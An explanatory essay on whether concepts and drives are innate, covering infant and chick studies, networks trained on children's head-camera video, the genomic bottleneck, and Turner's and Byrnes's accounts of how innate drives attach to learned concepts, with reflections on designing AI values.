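Two people who agree about which animals are dogs have usually seen similar dogs, but they also have similar genomes. If evolution shaped both their brains to divide the world into objects, animals and people, that shared structure may explain more of their agreement than the dogs they have seen. A machine lacks this structure unless someone builds it in, so it could study the same animals and form different concepts.

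This objection is about innate help in forming concepts, which is separate from innate motives. A brain could have a built-in tendency to pick out faces without caring about them, or a built-in craving for company without any idea of what a companion looks like. An essay in Asterisk describes a theory by Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, that places concept learning and innate motives in different parts of the brain. A learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, builds the world model almost from scratch, while a steering subsystem, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains fixed rules and issues rewards. The question here is how much innate help the learning subsystem gets, not how rewards become linked to learned concepts.

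Neural networks offer a way to test this. If a network without the innate structure learns a concept when trained on roughly what a baby sees, the concept doesn't require that structure. If the network fails to learn it, the result is harder to interpret, because babies also touch things, move around and have far more practice than any network trained this way so far.

### What babies expect of objects

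The Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke is the best-known defender of innate structure. Under her core knowledge hypothesis, infants have a few separate systems for understanding the world. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* lists their subjects as physics, psychology, number and space. Infants seem to expect objects to be solid and to go on existing when out of sight, and to expect people and animals to pursue goals efficiently.

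Babies can't say what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look. In Renée Baillargeon's best-known experiment, a baby watches a flat screen swing back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until she loses interest. The experimenter then puts a box in the screen's path. In one version, the screen rises, hides the box and stops against it. In the other, the screen completes its full swing, passing through the space where the box should be. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* recounts that infants as young as three and a half months looked longer at the full swing. They had already seen that swing many times, so a preference for novelty alone would have made them look longer at the shortened one. Baillargeon concluded that they knew the box was still there.

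Babies in the swinging-screen test may just have preferred the bigger movement. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* describes a test without a swinging screen, in which a cover opened to reveal either an object or an empty space. The experimenters measured the babies' pupils, which widen with surprise, and found evidence that 18-month-olds kept a hidden object in mind, but no such evidence for 10-month-olds. Searching also develops late. Nine-month-olds who have found a toy in one place often reach there again even after watching someone hide it elsewhere.

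Even if Baillargeon was right about the age, a three-and-a-half-month-old who is awake ten hours a day has already had about 1,000 hours to watch things disappear behind other things and come back. To find out whether a baby needs that experience, researchers would have to control everything she sees from birth.

### Chicks in virtual worlds

Researchers can do this with chicks. A newly hatched chick imprints on a conspicuous moving object, which means it becomes attached to the object and tries to rejoin it when separated from it. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) used imprinting to test what chicks expect of hidden objects.

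They hatched eight chicks in darkness and put each one alone in a chamber with displays that showed a virtual room. For four days the room contained one moving object and nothing for it to disappear behind. In the tests that followed, the object appeared at the far side of the chamber, and when the chick set off towards it, two panels rose from the virtual floor, one on each side of the object. In the easier trials, the object moved behind one of the panels. In the harder ones, a panel slid across to cover the object, then slid back with the object still behind it, so the chick saw only the panel move. The object stayed hidden for two minutes.

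The eight chicks had never before seen one thing hide another. Each completed more than 700 trials. In the first minute after the object vanished, all eight spent more time near the correct panel in the easier trials, and seven did so in the harder ones.

In a second experiment, four new chicks grew up in a room where the object repeatedly went behind one of two panels and came back out from behind the same one. Another four saw it go behind one panel and always come out from behind the other. This second group saw this thousands of times and never saw an ordinary return. In the tests, the panels stayed up and the object stayed hidden. If the second group had learned from experience, they should have waited at the opposite panel. All eight chicks waited at the panel the object had gone behind.

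Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and withstands contrary evidence. Four chicks per room is a small sample, though every chick showed the same result over many trials. I think a more serious worry is that a chick could pass the second experiment by walking to where it last saw the object, without representing the object as still existing. That strategy doesn't explain the results of the harder trials in the first experiment, where the chick last saw the object in the middle of the room.

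Evolution could build in a concept by giving the brain material to learn it from, without encoding the finished concept in the genome. Before an animal opens its eyes, waves of spontaneous activity cross its retinas. Each wave is a bounded patch that moves along a continuous path, much as the image of an object would. Wood and colleagues suggest that a brain could learn from these waves to expect objects to persist, if it strengthens connections between neurons that fire in close succession. Later experience still matters. Chicks reared with objects that visibly jump from place to place develop impaired object permanence.

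A learner with no bias, raised in the unnatural room, would have concluded, correctly for that room, that hidden things change sides. Its concept of a hidden object would have differed from the chicks', but the two concepts would have agreed if it had been raised in the ordinary world. So innate structure matters most to a concept when experience is scarce or contradicts that structure, and the objection is weaker for concepts that everyone learns from ordinary experience.

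### The same experience for a network

The Wood laboratory has also tested what a general learning method can learn from a chick's experience. In an earlier experiment, chicks spent their first week with a single object that turned through only 60 degrees. In the second week, they recognised it from 11 new viewpoint ranges. This is difficult because turning the object can change its image more than swapping it for a different object does.

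Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, built a virtual copy of the chamber and moved a simulated chick around it with a camera on its head. They collected 80,000 images for each of four rearing conditions, equivalent to just over two hours at ten images a second. They used these images to train vision transformers, networks that start with few assumptions about how images are laid out. This training used no labels. The learning rule made a network's representations of images from the same 300 milliseconds more alike, and its representations of other images less alike.

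Nearly all the trained networks did as well as the chicks or better, and the untrained networks did worst. Pandey and colleagues roughly estimate that a chick's visual system could learn from about 430,000 images in its first day, so the networks didn't need an unfair amount of data. They conclude that a generic learning system with no built-in knowledge of objects or space is enough for object recognition.

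The networks had some help from labels, which the chicks never got. To get answers from the networks, the researchers added a small classifier and trained it on labelled images, which in the main test came from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. But the networks still matched the chicks when the labelled images came from only one range, and they did better than chance with no labels.

The learning rule also contains the assumption that images seen a moment apart probably show the same thing. This is very general, but the researchers chose it because it suits a world of lasting objects. The experiment also tested only whether a network can recognise an object, not whether it expects a hidden object to remain where it was.

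### Faces, hands and helpers

In 1991 Mark Johnson and colleagues slowly moved head-shaped boards past babies, most of them less than an hour old. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a board with a face on it than one with the same features scrambled. Johnson and John Morton proposed that newborns have a crude template for faces, roughly three dark blobs in the positions of the eyes and mouth. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists recognizing face-like objects in the womb among the tasks that seem to be hard-coded into the developing nervous system.

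A template like this is far from the concept of a person, and some electrical sockets would match it. It probably serves to keep faces in view while the rest of the brain learns what faces are like. The Asterisk essay places such a detector in the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system that can respond to faces before the cortex has learned anything about them.

Simple cues can also build on one another. The essay describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, in which an infant starts with a detector for events where one thing sets another moving. The cause is often a hand, so the infant learns from these events what hands look like. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so an infant who can find both faces and hands can learn to tell where someone is looking. This helps the infant attend to the same thing as the adult, which is useful for learning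 words. The model shows that a few simple detectors could be enough for a learner to acquire the concept of gaze, but it doesn't establish that babies learn it this way.

Some psychologists have claimed that infants also evaluate other people's conduct. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes an experiment that Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom published in 2007. A puppet tried to climb a hill and failed. A second puppet bumped it up the hill and a third bumped it down. Infants of six and ten months then tended to reach for the helper. Critics replied that the infants might simply have liked seeing the climber bounce at the top of the hill in the helping scene. In a similar experiment with a puppet trying to open a box, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) set out to replicate that result in *Probing the Strength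 of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*.

If infants really do prefer helpers, evolution may have built in something close to the concepts people most want an AI to have. But two later studies found no such preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. In the largest test, run through the ManyBabies consortium, Lucca and colleagues ran the same experiment in 37 laboratories with more than 1,000 infants. Among those who saw the climbing puppet and gave usable data, 49 per cent chose the helper.

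*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) does report a preference, in an experiment that used a ball and measured looking instead of reaching. Looking may be the more sensitive measure. A baby might also understand which puppet helped but not prefer either one, so the failed replications are stronger evidence against an early preference for helpers than against an early concept of helping. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026) reports that some infant findings have replicated well across the consortium's projects and others haven't, and that larger samples alone won't fix the methods. The evidence so far doesn't establish that the concept of helping is innate.

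### Learning through a child's camera

Three families in a project called SAYCam put cameras on their children's heads, usually for an hour or two a week, from about six months of age to two and a half years. The recordings let researchers train networks on part of what a real child saw and heard.

Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained general-purpose vision networks on each child's video separately, without labels. An inductive bias is anything that inclines a learner towards some conclusions before it sees the data. The longest set of video, from a child known as S, ran to 194 hours, about one per cent of what a four-year-old has seen. Across nine tests, the network trained on S's video reached 70 per cent of the performance of a network trained on all of ImageNet, while an untrained network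 reached 19 per cent.

When Orhan and Lake then showed it ImageNet photographs, the network tended to place dogs near other dogs and vehicles near other vehicles, although it had not been taught either category. But it attended more to backgrounds than the ImageNet network did, and a companion model that filled in the missing halves of pictures had trouble producing plausible legs for a dog. Orhan and Lake leave open whether more video would fix these problems or the networks need a stronger built-in bias towards objects.

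To connect words with things, a network needs sound as well as pictures. In 2024 Vong and colleagues took 61 hours of S's recordings and paired what adults said with what the camera saw at the time. Their network learned to give matching pairs similar representations and mismatched pairs different ones. They then gave it a word, such as "ball", and four frames to choose from. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the work with automatic transcripts and with all three children:

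| What the network learned from | Categories tested | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 61 hours from S, transcribed by hand | 22 | 61.6 |
| The same videos, transcribed automatically | 22 | 56.9 |
| Different videos of S | 22 | 57.1 |
| All the videos of S | 22 | 63.2 |
| Captioned pictures from the web (a network called CLIP) | 22 | 66.7 |
| All the videos of S, harder test | 41 | 51 |
| All the videos of Y, harder test | 41 | 49 |
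| All the videos of A, harder test | 41 | 43 |

Guessing would score 25 per cent on the four-way choices. Child A's network may have done worst because A's parents often talked to each other about things the camera couldn't see. Vong and Lake conclude that a child's surroundings contain enough information to learn many common nouns without special biases about language. A score of 61.6 per cent still indicates only a modest vocabulary, though CLIP, trained on far more data, did only a little better on the same frames.

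A larger test gave a much worse result. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two standard kinds of network on BabyView, a newer collection with 863 hours of head-camera video. They tested the networks on rare and common words, adjectives and nouns, and eight grammatical constructions. Both kinds performed near chance. When trained instead on a similar amount of carefully captioned pictures, they came close to the standard version of CLIP.

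But people seldom describe what a baby is looking at. Lin and colleagues measured how much better speech matched video from the same moment than video chosen at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, captioned pictures scored 0.916 and BabyView scored 0.012. This is compatible with Vong and Lake's result, since they tested frequent nouns on frames from the child's own surroundings. But children learn far more than that from the same poorly matched speech and video, so they must have something these networks lack. It could be innate, such as the cues that lead children to follow someone's gaze. It could also be the chance to point at a dog and have someone name it.

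### Supplying a prior

One way to find out is to give a network the built-in help it lacks. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) added a bias towards picking out objects before matching them to words. On a forced-choice test built from child S's recordings, this bias improved accuracy slightly, by 2.6 percentage points over the original 2024 model.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, had much more success with objects and motion. Their network receives one full video frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to predict the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what things look like, but the network has to infer how they moved from the few visible patches of the second.

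To find an object after training, the researchers shift a single patch, say on a cup, and treat the pixels that the network predicts would move with it as the cup. The network doesn't need to be trained on outlines of objects. Trained on 868 hours of BabyView, it rivalled several systems that had learned from large sets of labelled outlines, although it did slightly worse than the best one. It also scored almost perfectly on most of a set of short physical predictions, such as what happens to an object when a hand pushes it. A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks.

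The network did substantially worse when Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames instead. They describe their approach as a small innate scaffold (the architecture, the learning rule and the procedures for getting answers out), with all the content learned from experience. The network's success challenges the strongest claims for innate knowledge, since it wasn't given any facts about objects. But it needed well-chosen structure to learn so much from so little video. It compares only two frames, so it can't show object permanence, and it learns nothing about named categories such as dogs.

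Researchers have also tested other networks trained on infants' video for object permanence, using a method borrowed from studies of babies, but the successes need careful interpretation. The network is shown a possible event and an impossible one, and it passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible one. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) checked whether the extra error occurred at the place and time of the violation. On events that broke the continuity of an object's movement, a network trained on SAYCam passed about 80 per cent of the time when they averaged the error over the whole scene, but only 54 per cent when they measured it where the violation happened, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. For a larger network trained on about two million videos, the same change raised the pass rate from 68 to 73 per cent. So it seems that a network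 can learn to expect objects to persist if it is trained on enough video, though nobody has shown that it can do so from as little visual experience as a chick does.

### How much fits in a genome

The genome also limits how much evolution could have built in. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. But a brain's wiring is far too complex for the genome to specify explicitly, so evolution has to compress it. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck.

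We can estimate how narrow it is. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, and each is one of four, which takes 2 bits:

genome = 3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 ≈ 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or about 775 megabytes

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing where every synapse leads would take:

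wiring = 10¹⁴ × 36 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

A full list of the human brain's synapses is almost 600,000 times too big for the genome, which has one bit for every 16,000 synapses. This understates the gap, because the genome also has to encode the rest of the body, and the list leaves out how strong each synapse is. The conclusion would hold even if the synapse count were off by a factor of several. The genome of a small worm called *C. elegans*, in contrast, is big enough to hold such a list. The worm has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 synapses, so a full list would take about 60,000 bits, and its genome holds 200 million.

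Most of the detail in a human brain must therefore come from general growth rules, chance and learning. The genome can't contain anything like an adult's knowledge, but it may still contain a lot. A template of three dark blobs on a 16 by 16 grid takes 256 bits, and the genome has room for millions of such templates. The calculation also applies only to arbitrary wiring. Useful wiring can be highly regular, so a short rule may be enough to specify it, just as one short rule in the Game of Life produces gliders anywhere on the grid.

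In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev and colleagues (2024) treat the problem as lossy compression. In their model, evolution adjusts a small genome, the genome produces a large network, and learning then adjusts the network. They find that the bottleneck favours simple circuit patterns that the network can reuse and adapt when its surroundings change. If brains work this way, we should expect innate help to be general. For example, an expectation that objects persist would be useful in almost any environment, but a detailed picture of a poodle would take up space in the genome and soon go out of date.

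Whatever evolution supplies fits in less space than many ordinary computer programs, which is fairly encouraging for engineers. But they still don't know what to write, because a genome works inside a growing embryo, and nobody can yet read a concept, or even a bias towards one, from a DNA sequence.

### Which concepts need the help

Learning the concepts of dogs, chairs and other visible things seems to take little more than a general learning rule and plenty of experience. The same is probably true of diamond, since evolution can't have prepared anyone for carbon lattices. Learning to divide a scene into objects is much faster with the right built-in structure, and Aw and colleagues have shown that designers can supply some of it. Chicks seem to start with object permanence, but large networks may be able to learn it from video. The detectors that help babies find faces and hands seem easy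 to copy.

Nobody knows how much the concepts that matter most for an AI's goals, such as pain, helping and a good life, depend on innate structure in people. The research on helpers shows how hard it is to find out by studying babies. A system trained on human writing gets some of this structure indirectly, because people who had it wrote the text. The system may learn to use such concepts much as people do, at least in the situations they wrote about.

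Designers who supply an innate bias must also decide how firmly to fix it. Aw and colleagues note that built-in structure is most useful when data is limited, and that scale is enough when data is abundant. A superhuman system would presumably have abundant data, so its training could override a bias that was only a starting point. Designers could prevent this by stopping training from changing that part of the system, much as critical periods in early development may limit later learning in chicks. But four of the chicks kept waiting at the wrong panel after thousands of demonstrations, and a machine with a fixed concept could be just as slow to detect that the concept no longer fits the world.

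## How do innate drives attach to concepts that are learned later?

A newly hatched chick seems to expect hidden objects to persist, and it also wants to be near one particular object. An innate bias in how the brain learns might explain the expectation, but not the wanting. People also have to learn about many things, such as a friend or a dog, before they can care about them.

*Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) compares this with a problem that AI designers face. Suppose we want an AI to value trees for their own sake, and we try to write a goal that looks up the number of trees in its world model. Before training, we can't say which parts of the network will represent trees, or in what format. We therefore can't make the goal refer to the AI's concept of trees, even if that concept ends up much like ours.

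Turner thinks genes can't specify a connection from the neurons that will one day represent death to a circuit that produces fear. Most of our concepts probably form in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he thinks probably starts out with random connections. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. He accepts that genes help to build the whole adult brain, including its concept of death, just as training code helps to build a network's concept of a tree. But he claims that neither genes nor training code can include a ready-made detector that fires when, and only when, the finished mind thinks of death or of trees.

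Genes can use raw sensations, because the nerve cells that carry them are in predictable places. For example, genes could wire a detector for cute faces to the cells leading from the eye and have it trigger a reward. Turner doubts that genes could specify a detector for thinking about your family, planning to cheat on your partner or believing that someone has higher status than you. He also doubts that they could specify one for ontological shifts, such as when a child learns that animals consist of cells. No innate routine can detect that change and repair her motives, so if she goes on loving her dog, there must be some other reason.

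### The three-way choice

Turner concludes that at least one of these must be true:

1. The problem can be solved, and the genome solved it.
2. The genome solved it in some way that we can't copy for AI.
3. The genome has no direct access to most of these concepts.

Turner argues for the third. The first would be the most useful to someone who wants to choose what an AI cares about, because there would be a working method to look for. If the second were true, the human case would be a valid existence proof, but nobody could use it. If Turner is right about the third, people come to care about friends and dogs without anything having located those concepts in their brains. He hopes that designers can guide an AI's values by similarly indirect means, and his plan for training an AI to value diamonds relies on this. But if he is right, the human case contains few, if any, examples of a drive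 wired directly to a learned concept.

One reader dismissed the second possibility, assuming enough time for research, and expected the first and third each to be partly true. The genome might use rough stand-ins for some concepts, such as family and status, and have no access to others.

One objection to Turner's argument is that a concept might form in roughly the same place in everyone, so genes could specify a circuit that reads from that place. For example, the visual system learns to detect edges in one region and shapes in another, and perhaps the concept of a person forms at a predictable distance from both. Turner replies that the brain's functional areas develop very differently in people blind from birth, so the circuit would read from the wrong place. Since blind people care about others too, he infers that the circuit either doesn't exist or isn't an important reason why people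 care about one another.

Turner may overstate how different blind people's brains are. In 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues scanned people blind from birth while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. Faces produced a stronger response than the other objects in part of the fusiform gyrus, roughly where sighted people have an area that responds to faces. But an area like this contains a great many neurons, and it is much easier to find than the few that represent a particular idea. Steve Byrnes, the safety researcher whose work Asterisk describes, says most people might store the concept of death in the same small patch of cortex, but probably not in the same individual neurons, and young children may not have the concept at all.

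Turner acknowledges that checking a fixed location is only one way to build a detector. He originally gave less than a 4 per cent chance that evolution had found some other way to detect thoughts about people. After a conversation with another researcher, he estimated an 8 per cent chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events. He lowered this to 3 per cent partly because of a 1950s dispute about why chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz had called pecking innate, and Daniel Lehrman replied that it develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman argued that calling a behaviour innate doesn't explain how it develops, which is a good reason to ask for a mechanism but doesn't show that none exists.

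### Older circuits and crude stand-ins

One possible mechanism is Yudkowsky's idea that our desires evolved together with our mental representations. For example, we represent colours in three dimensions, and we represent other people partly by using our own brains to simulate theirs. If genes fix the format of a representation, they can also build something that reads it. This is plausible for colour but less so for concepts like dogs or debts, because the innate aids to learning that researchers have found so far are mostly general biases, which don't determine how a brain stores a particular concept.

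A reviewer of Turner's post thought it had overlooked how old our motives are. Evolution built circuits for managing hunger and danger long before the cortex existed. The cortex receives signals from these circuits through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, and learns to predict them. Its concept of a lion therefore develops together with a prediction of what a lion does to the body. On this view, the brain learns about dangerous things partly by predicting fear, so nothing has to search the finished world model for them.

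The reviewer said anyone could check this by imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon and noticing how their own body reacts. Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older circuits, but asked what evidence showed that the genome has meaningful access to abstract concepts. The exercise doesn't provide that evidence, because we would react the same way if we had learned the association entirely from experience.

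Evolutionary history supports the first part of the reviewer's argument. According to *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026), evolution added new circuits to old ones instead of replacing them, and many ancient circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem remain essential. The second part is less certain. Feldman, Bliss-Moreau and Lindquist, in *The neurobiology of interoception and affect*, agree that interoception relies on prediction, but they say that cognitive science lacks a clear account of how signals from the internal organs become feelings. The idea also works best for motives with an obvious bodily signal, such as hunger, and it is harder to see which bodily signal would identify your sister.

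In the discussion of Turner's post, another reader proposed that the genome supplies a crude stand-in for the concept. In imprinting, an innate detector responds to any large moving thing that stays nearby, which is normally the chick's mother. While the detector is active, the brain learns in detail what she looks like, and the learned concept gradually takes over from the detector. The detector only has to distinguish the mother from whatever else is around at that age. If a person or a glider is around, the chick may attach itself to that, which is the sort of mistake this theory predicts.

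Turner replied that a chick can see its mother, so imprinting doesn't show how the genome could reach a concept with no simple appearance. He couldn't think of a stand-in for "someone is cheating me" reliable enough to explain why people are so keen to punish cheats. The reader had claimed only that stand-ins work reasonably well in normal surroundings. That may be good enough for evolution, but designers who want one particular outcome would need more reliable stand-ins.

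### The objection from heritability

Turner and Pope later developed shard theory, which holds that people learn most of their values during their lives and that fairly simple innate reward circuits shape that learning. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022), in *The heritability of human values*, objected that this left too little to the genes. He pointed out that human values are heritable and that genes influence the structure of the whole brain, including the cortex. He also noted that behavioural traits tend to become more heritable as people grow up, and argued that heritability should instead fall with age if experience became the main influence after birth.

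Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences between people. It doesn't show how genes produce their effects. Suppose identical twins grow up apart and both take up rock climbing. They may have inherited a taste for excitement and found the same way to satisfy it, without any gene that encodes the concept of rocks.

Byrnes gave this sort of explanation for the rise with age. People with similar innate rewards tend to end up living in similar ways, but it takes them time to find what suits them. A girl might be disposed to like authoritarian politics, but she won't become an authoritarian until she hears the arguments. Byrnes accepts that genes set the cortex's large-scale wiring, but he thinks each area still has to learn its own patterns.

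Miller also argued that genes build a spine without anything scanning a finished spine to work out how to make one. He is right that natural selection can find solutions without understanding the problem, so Turner's failure to think of a mechanism is only weak evidence that there isn't one. But a spine grows in the same place in everyone, while a drive has to connect to a concept that forms later and differently in each brain, so something has to guide the connection. Miller granted that his criticisms weren't necessarily fatal to shard theory.

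### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes has probably made the most detailed attempt to explain what guides it. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, last revised in March 2025, he imagines that an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid. Your brain represents this as activity in some set of neurons, and that activity has to trigger an innate desire for people to like you. Genes can't specify the connection, because you learned about Rita and politics during your life. Saying that the brain learns the connection isn't enough either, because the learning process needs a signal that indicates when it is right. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem.

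In *Two subsystems*, a chapter he revised in January 2026, Byrnes adds detail to his division of the brain into learning and steering subsystems. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume, and its output is useless at first. Byrnes compares the steering subsystem's fixed rules to tax software code that attaches a form whenever a total exceeds a certain amount. One rule might give you goosebumps when you are cold, and another might reward you for eating when you are hungry. These rules can't refer to debt or popularity unless something converts those concepts into a signal the steering subsystem can use.

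In this design, each subsystem needs its own senses. A dark shape expanding above a mouse is often a bird diving at it, and the mouse has to run at once. Its visual cortex might learn to recognise such shapes, but genes can't specify in advance which neurons will do so. The mouse therefore has a second visual system in the brainstem, where genes can wire a simple detector directly to a circuit for running away. Byrnes thinks an engineer would also build two systems, though a writer on the brain had called the duplication clumsy.

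### Training a fear of spiders

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026) explains how the two subsystems connect. It is a 26-page preprint that began as a forum post, and its third version appeared on the research repository Zenodo in May 2026.

He begins with an innate detector for spiders. It responds to a simple pattern of shape and movement, so it will sometimes react to a centipede and miss a spider that is sitting still. You feel a jolt when it fires, but you also feel one when somebody tells you there is a spider behind you, which the detector can't pick up.

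To explain this, Byrnes proposes predictors, small groups of neurons that learn which thoughts tend to accompany an innate reaction. He describes them in words, but a simple version is easy to write down. Let each *x* be 1 if a certain concept is active and 0 if it isn't, and give each concept a weight, *w*, that starts at 0:

prediction = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

change in each *w* = learning rate × (innate signal − prediction) × *x*

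Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, the detector sends a signal of 1 when it fires, and you are thinking only about the spider. The concept of a spider has a weight of 0.5 after one encounter, 0.75 after the second, and 0.875 after the third. The word "spider" then produces a prediction of 0.875 even when the detector doesn't fire, and the steering subsystem can respond to the prediction as if it had.

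Genes only had to connect the predictor to a broad area where concepts like "spider" form, and give it a signal to learn from. Whenever the detector fired, the predictor gave more weight to input from the neurons that were active at the time, so genes didn't have to specify where the spider concept would form.

But this simple rule fails in two cases. If you are daydreaming about a singer when the spider appears, both concepts are active and each gains a weight of 0.5. Their total prediction of 1 matches the signal, so learning stops and you stay half afraid of the singer. And if you only imagine a spider, the detector sends no signal, so the prediction counts as an error and the rule halves the spider concept's weight.

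Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents both mistakes by controlling attention and the learning rate. When the detector fires, it forces your attention from the daydream to the spider. When you are imagining something instead of attending to what you see, the predictor still gives an output, but its learning rate drops to zero.

### From spiders to friends

Innate drives are harder to attach to people, because what matters about a friend is often how she feels, and no simple detector can pick that up. Byrnes thinks the brain solves this by reusing predictors trained on a person's own feelings. If someone punches you in the stomach, you cringe, and a predictor learns which concepts go with cringing. When you watch someone else get punched in the stomach, some of the same concepts become active, so the predictor produces a weaker version of the same output.

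That output has to be distinguishable from a feeling of your own. Byrnes proposes that innate detectors for faces, voices and so on trigger a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of a person". This signal cuts off attention to your own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second, so any concept of a feeling that is active then probably describes the other person.

Suppose your boss, Zoe, is a tyrant. One predictor takes visual concepts as input and has learned that you become tense when Zoe approaches. Another takes concepts of feelings as input and has learned only that the concept of tension goes with being tense. When you notice that Zoe looks tense, the second predictor's output gives the steering subsystem a signal of how she seems to feel. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It doesn't necessarily involve kindness, since envy and gloating also depend on recognising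 what someone else feels.

The steering subsystem can use this output because it already has its own signals for pain, arousal and pleasure. It has no signal for a saxophone, so no innate rule can respond to Zoe looking at one. Byrnes therefore predicts that social instincts react to what other people seem to feel, and never directly to what they see or think.

His main example is a circuit for compassion and spite. Its basic rule amounts to something like this:

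reward = importance × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure

Importance runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much seems to be at stake. Friendship runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and apparent pleasure runs from −1 for misery to 1 for delight. If a friend with a score of 0.8 seems fairly unhappy, at −0.5, and the encounter has an importance of 1, the reward is 1 × 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4. You feel bad, and you have a reason to help her. If she were an enemy with a score of −0.8, the reward would be 0.4 and you would enjoy her unhappiness.

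Byrnes suggests that the friendship score rises when good things happen around a person, for example when she gives you food while you are hungry, though he expects many other influences. None of the innate signals contains the adult concept of a friend, but predictors learn to associate these reactions with the particular person, so you can be glad to hear that she is doing well even when she is in another country.

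Byrnes thinks the same circuit also produces a desire for admiration. When someone makes eye contact with you, they are usually thinking about you, and this is also when you are most sensitive to how they feel. You will therefore learn mainly to want people to feel good about you if your circuit responds mostly to eye contact, and you will learn more compassion if it responds just as readily to strangers across the street.

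### What the evidence supports

Byrnes says he is very confident in the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident in the control of attention and the empathetic simulations. He describes the specific social circuits as much more speculative, and oversimplified at best.

The best evidence for innate rules in the steering subsystem comes from simpler drives. A group of neurons in the hypothalamus seems to respond to undernourishment by producing hunger, making food rewarding and reducing fertility, among other things. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, cite experiments in which stimulating particular cell groups made rodents thirsty or nauseous. They also describe rare cases in which people felt despair, shame or extreme generosity after stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus. So these regions seem to affect more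 than bodily needs, at least in people who have already learned what is shameful.

Chen and Macosko also point to a pattern in recent maps of the mouse brain, which sort neurons by the genes they use. The cortex has an enormous number of neurons but relatively few types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem have many more types, often in small groups. We would expect this if the cortex runs a few general learning methods and the older regions contain many separate rules, but it doesn't show that the older regions train predictors. Chen and Macosko's review also has not been peer reviewed, and they thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing, so they don't independently support his account.

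Evidence for the social circuit is thinner. In experiments that Byrnes cites, rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them. He admits that these rats may have found another rat's happy squeaks rewarding, which wouldn't require simulating its feelings. He also knows of no evidence that rats go out of their way to spite rats they dislike. Nobody has found the neurons that are supposed to keep the friendship score or those that are supposed to signal that you are thinking of a person. Byrnes suggests looking for the second group by finding the brainstem's face detector and tracing where its signals go.

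He argues for empathetic simulations partly because, if the rest of his model is correct, he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. He acknowledges that there might be no solution, in which case he would have to give up the idea that the cortex learns from scratch.

His account would fit Turner's third possibility better than the first, because genes supply detectors, rules and connections, and everything else comes from ordinary learning. But the dispute is then partly about what counts as access, since a predictor that reliably responds to thoughts of a friend gives innate circuitry a kind of access to the concept. Genes didn't specify what the predictor would detect, but they made it likely that most people would develop such a predictor.

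### A simple teacher inside the brain

If Byrnes is right, the brain's steering subsystem does something like directing a learner that understands vastly more than it does. This bears on the earlier objection to relying on the human case, which was that no parent or teacher has ever had to do so. Asterisk describes the steering subsystem as a teacher built into the brain. It can't represent mortgages or friendships, but it shapes the motives of a learning subsystem that can. Byrnes guesses that describing the innate reward rules would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions.

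So a simple system can sometimes guide one with a far richer world model, contrary to the strongest form of the objection. The steering subsystem can do this without reading the whole model, as long as predictors learn to produce a few outputs in a form its rules can use. It can also deliver rewards directly, redirect attention and change how quickly parts of the brain learn. No parent has these powers over a child, and they make the steering subsystem more like an engineer training a neural network than a schoolteacher.

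It is much harder to say whether this teaching succeeds. Byrnes's compassion circuit can produce a person who mainly wants to help others or one who mainly wants their admiration. Evolution didn't specify either outcome in advance, so we can't call one a success and the other a failure. But a designer who wanted a helpful AI and got one that sought approval would have failed, even if every part had worked as Byrnes describes. He says a programmer might like to install a drive to do whatever a supervisor wants, but notes that nobody knows how to build one.

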